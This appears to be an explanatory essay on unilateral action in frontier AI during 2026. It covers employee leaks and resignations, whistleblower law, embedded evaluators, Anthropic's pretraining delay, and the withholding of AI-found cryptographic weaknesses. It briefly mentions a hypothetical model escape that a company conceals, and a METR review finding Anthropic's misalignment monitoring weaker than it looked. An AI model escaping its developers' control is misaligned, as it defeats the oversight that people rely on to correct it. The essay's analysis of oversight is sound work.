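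A public warning affects the outcome more than a quiet resignation does, because it draws attention that nobody can take back. In Coxon's case the attention was enormous, but he could not have counted on it, because Leike, a far more senior researcher, had reached a small fraction of the audience with a similar message. His peers were not holding the opinion back either. Altman and Amodei had signed a statement about extinction in 2023, and Il Sole 24 Ore reports that Coxon and Amodei had both signed an appeal backed by more than a thousand researchers. A resignation with a public warning is therefore only weakly unilateralist in the structural sense and, unless the employee has promised to keep quiet, barely unilateralist in the procedural sense.

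A leak fits the definition almost perfectly, because anyone with access can do it alone and nobody can retrieve a document that has reached the internet. If a disclosure is harmful enough to have a value of V* = −3, a single employee has only about a 1 in 740 chance of mistaking it for a good one. But if 1,000 employees have access and judge independently, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is 74%. If they could only report to a regulator that kept the facts confidential and was as fallible as any one of them, the regulator would act only if it made the same mistake, which would reduce the chance to about 0.1%.

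What an employee leaks matters at least as much as how many employees could leak it. If an employee reports that a company hid an escape by one of its models, the public learns of a danger and competitors gain little. Leaked training code or model weights would help any competitor or foreign government that obtained them. The boundary between confidential facts and ordinary discussion can be unclear, as it was in Aschenbrenner's dispute with OpenAI. When Hubinger said that Anthropic lacked a plan for superintelligence, he was both giving an opinion and reporting something about his employer, though a reader of the company's publications might have guessed it.

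### Whether worried staff should leave

Yoshua Bengio (2026) publicly appealed to staff on 8 October in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. His research helped create deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, and he addressed researchers he had trained. He admitted that he had spent years playing down his colleagues' warnings so that he could keep doing work he loved. He argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He did not expect adequate regulation in time.

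Bengio acknowledged "real reasons to continue", above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He was also recruiting for LawZero, the non-profit he had founded to build safe AI. He told readers that it needed people like them and that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. This makes his appeal more practical, because researchers who leave for a well-funded safety project can keep working on the problem. It also gives Bengio an interest in the answer, which he did not hide.

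The usual argument for staying is that someone worse would take the job. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes safety researchers who feel trapped by this argument. They believe that if their companies stop, less conscientious people will take over, and that if their companies continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Because someone else would fill the job, a researcher does less good by staying, and a capabilities researcher prevents less harm by leaving. The argument therefore supports staying mainly for people whose work is useful and whose successors would do it badly.

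A stronger reason to stay is that when the most worried employees resign, those who remain are more likely to approve a release wrongly. If five senior employees decide by majority on a release with V* = −1, they wrongly approve it 3.1% of the time. If the two with the lowest estimates have resigned in protest, the other three approve it 18.1% of the time, because two mistaken people now make a majority.

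Bengio could answer that the staff have no such vote. If senior employees are the most worried, as Marks wrote, worry inside a company has not been enough to stop it from racing. Defenders of staying can point to Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model, although it is unclear how much worried employees influenced it. Each person's choice probably depends on whether managers have ever changed a decision because that person objected, which they know better than any outsider.

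Benton took a middle course. He left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's colleagues began posting, and said he would join METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI systems. He argued that politicians would never find the will to restrain AI while nobody outside the companies could see the most advanced work, since a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He wanted companies to disclose how fast their capabilities were growing, report accidents and near misses, and submit to outside assessment. The public could then learn of a danger without waiting for an employee to leak it.

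### What the law protects

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass reports to their directors every quarter.

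The act gives the signatories of 2024 part of what they wanted, since an employee can now report some dangers that break no law. But it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Robinson's work plausibly qualified, while Coxon's work on pretraining plausibly did not. The act doesn't protect warnings to the press or on social media. Even a well-founded complaint about a rushed culture would be unlikely to qualify as a report of a specific and substantial danger. The attorney general can seek fines under the act but cannot use it to halt a model.

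The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, would go further. It would cover contractors as well as employees and protect reports to Congress, federal agencies or a supervisor about security lapses or a company's failure to deal with a substantial danger. It would also stop companies from making staff sign these rights away. But a federal law could also remove protections. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubted that the draft bill Anthropic had circulated was clearly better than nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

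Employees can also take warnings to financial regulators. As both companies prepared to sell shares to the public, they had to describe their risks to investors, perhaps including existential ones. An employee who believes these disclosures are misleading can go to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and federal law already protects people who report possible securities violations to it. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements discouraged staff from speaking to regulators. However, the SEC exists to protect investors, so it can punish a company for concealing a danger but not for carrying on after describing the danger accurately.

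People can report breaches of the EU's AI Act to the European Commission's AI Office, which opened an anonymous online channel in November 2025.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff now had access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto the METR staff's reports, but it can insist on narrow redactions, and its other evaluators see less and have weaker rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

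| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Six METR staff, with others on narrower terms | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire |
| What they see | Much of what an employee can | Whatever falls within an agreed scope |
| Limits on publishing | Narrow redactions for METR, tighter limits for others | Redaction of confidential information, requests for delay |

Such limits had already kept some evidence out of a METR report. *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, October 2026) examined the company's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mostly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. But it considered Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The public version of the review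 omits some examples that persuaded METR that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked, so readers have to take part of the evidence on trust.

This is still much better than leaving the matter to one worried employee. An evaluator can compare what several employees say, ask the company for its side, and publish a conclusion without revealing a training method. But the comparison with banks makes the arrangement look stronger than it is. Bank examiners work for the state and have its powers, whereas the AI companies chose their evaluators and agreed terms with them. An evaluator can publish an alarming finding, but it cannot order anyone to stop.

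### When no channel is adequate

A channel is adequate if the employee can use it safely and the person who receives the warning understands the subject and can act on the danger in time. SB 53 protects some employees but does not give the attorney general power to halt a model. Embedded evaluators understand the subject but have no legal power. An employee who works on pretraining and fears an accident within weeks may have no adequate channel.

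The criticism that the employee skipped procedure is then much weaker, because no working procedure existed. Ellsberg is easier to defend because he went to the Senate first, and the 2024 letter likewise treats leaking as a last resort.

The structural argument still applies. A thousand people with the same access can still produce a harmful leak, and the lack of a regulator doesn't make any of them a better judge. Someone in this position should still ask why nobody else has spoken. If ten equally well-informed colleagues were all free to disclose something and none did, their silence would be overwhelming evidence against disclosure under the model. But suppose nine out of ten employees would keep quiet whatever they believed, because they fear for their jobs or shares. Ten silences then make it only about twice as likely that the disclosure is harmful (V* = −1) as that it is good (V* =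 +1). A company that frightens its staff into silence therefore weakens the evidence that might otherwise stop a would-be leaker.

An employee can also choose the mildest act that would work. Someone who thinks the industry is moving too fast can say so, as Coxon did, without revealing any documents. Someone who knows that a company has concealed a dangerous incident may need to disclose facts, but can usually describe the incident without publishing the logs, and can show the logs to a regulator or legislator before showing them to a journalist. If regulators and legislators refuse to act and lives are at stake, that employee's case for telling the press is at least as good as Ellsberg's. An employee who published training code to prove that AI was advancing too quickly would have a much weaker case, because rivals could use the code to advance even faster.

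## Companies that slow down or withhold findings on their own decision, 2026

An employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast can warn people or resign, but the managers of a frontier developer can also slow their own company down. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that Anthropic had slowed down. Five days later, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and would not publish their methods. In both cases, a few managers made a decision that could affect a great many people outside their companies.

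### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called Anthropic's measures "voluntary and unilateral". The best known was to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*, reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

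Anthropic's existing models stayed on sale. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety-related work. As an experiment, the company would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research on more capable ones.

Amodei had argued for a slower pace since September. In his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that work on preventing risks needed time to keep up. But he considered a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. He did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expected great benefits from it, and thought it was possible to build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever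 came to believe otherwise.

### How much time the delay buys

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thought this was slightly too low. The effect is small largely because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company can start the January run with better methods than it had in November.

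The 14-day wait may matter more, since it would apply to every new frontier model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much it would delay superintelligence. The table combines their figures with Lifland's, on the assumption that the wait continues for as long as AI is speeding up its own development.

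| Waiting period | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's experiment) | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days (Amodei's proposal for a law) | about 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

These numbers come from a single model of a process that nobody has observed, and Lifland stressed that they are very uncertain. They still fall well short of what Amodei hopes for. Gould and Bostock quote his September remark that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

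Regardless of the forecasters' model, a company can't postpone the first dangerous AI by more than its lead over the next developer. If its closest rival is three months behind, a six-week halt gains up to six weeks, but a two-year halt gains only three months. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. So even if every American company stopped together, they would gain about a year at most, unless Chinese developers slowed down too. Chinese developers might slow down somewhat without any agreement, because followers learn from the leaders' models. Still, these figures support Lifland's view that a long slowdown needs international coordination.

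Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thought the September essay had proposed slowing to 50 and the new measures amounted to slowing only to 85, when the driver needed to stop. In his comparison, a slower driver still goes over the edge. Amodei's case depends on using the extra time to find out where the edge is, so the staff Anthropic moved to safety work matter at least as much as the six weeks.

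### Restraint is not a veto

The delay was unilateral in the ordinary sense, as Amodei said, but barely unilateralist. Anthropic left OpenAI, Google and everyone else free to train whatever they liked. If five developers could each train a harmful model (V* = −1), one developer's withdrawal only lowers the chance that someone trains it from 57.8% to 49.9%. Anthropic had no veto that would settle the matter for everyone, and it could reverse its decision at any time.

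Amodei hoped to influence other companies by example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When new recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few people have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked this approach but objected that a company at the front of the field also induces others to race towards superintelligence. He argued that if the best safety practices are still inadequate, the benefits of the first race do not justify the second.

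Rivals would also need a much clearer signal before they slowed down. In Katja Grace's hypothetical game, with a 50% chance of disaster, a player benefits from holding back only if it thinks its rival is less than 20% likely to build. A competitor that hears Anthropic will resume in January has little reason to put the chance that low.

One commenter on StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic's refusal to stop outright. Suppose its leaders put the chance of a good outcome at 80% if Anthropic builds the technology and 60% if somebody else does. Leaving the race while others continue would then lower that chance. The reasoning is valid, but every rival can make the same argument, so Anthropic would need evidence from outside the company that it is safer.

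Outsiders also have trouble confirming that a delay is real. Another commenter asked whether Anthropic might have just finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Someone replied that an employee would probably expose such an egregious pretence. The evaluators now working inside the company could also check, if they are allowed to publish on the subject.

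### Publishing an attack on HAWK

A company that withholds a discovery similarly depends on other people's restraint, because withholding it achieves little once somebody else publishes. But a single company can make the discovery public by publishing it, even if all the others would have withheld it.

Digital signatures let a computer check that a message or website is genuine. HAWK was an experimental signature scheme designed to withstand future quantum computers. Its inventors had entered it in a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a company researcher, working with the AI model Claude Mythos Preview, found in about 60 hours that HAWK was much weaker than its designers had thought.

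Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and gave advance copies of its results to partners in the US government and industry. On 28 July it published the attack, and the researcher posted it to NIST's public mailing list. According to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours, and the designers withdrew HAWK roughly 17 hours after the post. They had at least four weeks to consider the attack in private before it was published.

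Anyone who found this weakness could have published it, and publication could not have been undone. Other people were close to finding it. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) quotes Daan van Gent, who had worked on attacking HAWK and believed that only one modest step had been missing. A human reached similar results later the same week. If that person was working independently, Anthropic's silence would have kept the weakness secret for only a few days.

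Even so, this publication was not unilateralist. Nobody else was holding back such findings, since NIST publishes its candidates so that people will attack them. Anthropic consulted the people with the most to lose and used the competition's own channel. HAWK was not yet in use, so publication put nobody's data at risk.

Anthropic recognised that it had been dealing with an easy case. It said academia, government and industry would all need to help answer what researchers should do if an AI found a weakness in a system that people already rely on, a question Anthropic itself faced by December.

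### The findings that Anthropic and OpenAI kept back

On 2 December three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", and Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

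The next day *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic, weeks earlier, to pause their cryptography research. The agency reportedly wanted them to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with it. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, wrote that the newspaper relied on unnamed sources and that neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request by 4 December. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported that the Trump administration had asked for a pause, but said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported that the NSA denied on 8 December that it was slowing AI.

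In the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the companies said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and promptly reported them to the government. They had then consulted officials closely on "what to disclose and when" and had restricted access to the findings. They announced no pause, but were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They supported the government's call for a faster move to newer encryption standards, which the weaknesses do not affect, and planned to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

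Disclosing such a weakness fits the structural sense of "unilateralist" very well. At least two companies had made such discoveries, and anyone who knew the details could have put them online permanently. Suppose ten groups eventually find the same weakness, and publishing it before the world has changed its encryption would be seriously harmful (V* = −2). The chance that at least one of them publishes it that early is 20.6%. Anthropic and OpenAI can lower that chance by staying silent, but they can't eliminate it.

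Their statement was itself an irreversible disclosure. Defenders learned from it that they needed to hurry, but attackers also learned that there was something to find, much as other laboratories had learned from OpenAI's GPT-2 paper what a larger model could do. The companies named no algorithm, which limited the help to attackers but left many people unsure whether the problem affected them. The Rupture Brief pointed out, for example, that readers cannot tell from the statement whether the mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures is among the weak parts.

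### Whether to stop looking

A day before the statement, Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argued that people should treat publishing and research as separate questions. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports responsible disclosure, particularly when defenders need time to respond, but opposes slowing the research itself. Goldwasser argues that people trust a cryptographic system because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

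The case for a pause is that the research produces results worth stealing. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared that China might take the companies' work and use it to make its own progress. The companies had not broken the internet's encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

Whether pausing research is better depends partly on the risk of theft and how much damage a warning would prevent. To use invented numbers, suppose a hostile government has a 20% chance of finding a weakness by itself, and a 30% chance of stealing it if an American company finds it first. If the company pauses, the government gets the weakness 20% of the time, and its victims have no warning. If the research continues, the government gets it 44% of the time, but defenders have had a chance to prepare. Continuing is better only if the warning prevents more than about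 55% of the damage. If better security cuts the chance of theft to 5%, the government's chance of getting the weakness falls to 24%, and the warning needs to prevent only about 17% of the damage.

Goldwasser's position is therefore stronger when laboratories are secure and defenders respond quickly. For the same reason, Amodei's delay has a use that the forecasts of dangerous capabilities don't cover, because it was partly meant to make Anthropic's model weights harder to steal.

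### Authority without deliberation

Anthropic has the authority to decide when to train its own models, and a company that discovers a mathematical weakness is normally free to keep quiet about it. No one has identified a procedure that either decision skipped. But a company can have the authority to make a decision without having deliberated with the people it affects.

In their 2023 paper *Democratising AI*, Elizabeth Seger, Aviv Ovadya and colleagues distinguished four meanings of the phrase: letting more people use AI, letting more people help develop it, sharing its profits more widely, and giving more people influence over decisions about it. These aims can conflict. For instance, a company that publishes a model's weights gives more people access, but may do so without asking anyone who would be harmed by its misuse. Seger and her co-authors thought wider participation in governance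 should settle such conflicts, partly because it would reduce unilateral decision-making.

A defender of the companies could reply that private firms routinely make lawful decisions that affect millions of people. A supermarket doesn't hold a vote before it closes a branch, and the economy would barely function if it had to. This is a good defence of Anthropic's delay, because nobody had a right to the new model and a customer who wanted it in November can use a competitor's. It is a weaker defence of decisions about cryptography, because people don't choose the mathematics that protects their bank accounts or medical records, and most have no practical way to opt out.

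Another reply is that deliberation takes too long. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to greet another tree. Companies sometimes do have to act within hours, for example when somebody is already exploiting a weakness. But VandeHei reports that the companies and the administration had been discussing cryptography privately since the summer. They had months to consult more widely, but the need for secrecy prevented it.

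Asking the public whether to reveal a weakness would reveal it, but people can agree on a procedure before anyone has a secret to protect. Software researchers often give a company a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to repair a fault before they publish it. A similar rule for cryptography would need a much longer period, since replacing encryption across the internet takes years. Without knowing about any particular weakness, legislators could decide in public who must hear of a discovery, how long its finder may withhold it, and which independent cryptographers should review that choice.

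Amodei has also asked for laws to govern the pace of AI, which partly answers the complaint that he wants to set it himself. Karpf (2026) had raised that complaint in September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A voluntary delay does not answer that objection, because the company that starts the delay also decides when to end it.

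### Consulting one agency

The companies consulted the government about the cryptographic findings, so they did not decide entirely alone. In narrow statistical terms this helps, because replacing two fallible judges with one lowers the chance of a harmful disclosure (V* = −1) from 29.2% to 15.9%. Any single judge would lower it by the same amount, even one with no special claim to decide.

The NSA has such a claim because it knows more about cryptography than almost any other body and answers to an elected president, which gives American voters some control over it. But it breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting its own country's, so it may have reasons to value a weakness that the public would want fixed. In this case it publicly urged a faster move to safer encryption, which counts against that suspicion. Foreigners who rely on the same encryption have no vote over the NSA,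 and the same limit applies to any national decision about AI.

Collective deliberation also requires that people outside the group making the decision can hear its reasons and object to them. NIST's contest came closer to this, even though only specialists took part, because the attack was public and other experts could check it before HAWK's designers decided what to do. Goldwasser wanted independent cryptographers to work with the companies and the agencies, but the joint statement mentions consulting only the government.

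The NSA's role may extend well beyond cryptography. VandeHei reports that it examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He likened this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he thought the handling of the cryptographic findings looked smart and proactive. If the report is right, the government has been stopping other developers, which Anthropic could not do by delaying its own model.

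Like any veto, this one blocks some good models along with the harmful ones. If a release needs the approval of both its developer and an equally fallible agency, a good model (V* = +1) goes unreleased 29.2% of the time. Developers and outside experts can point out the agency's mistakes if it gives its reasons in public, but if it acts in secret, most of them don't know there was a decision to contest. Amodei's proposals for legislation would let the government block dangerous models, but in a passage that Lifland quotes, he asked for a well-defined process to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".
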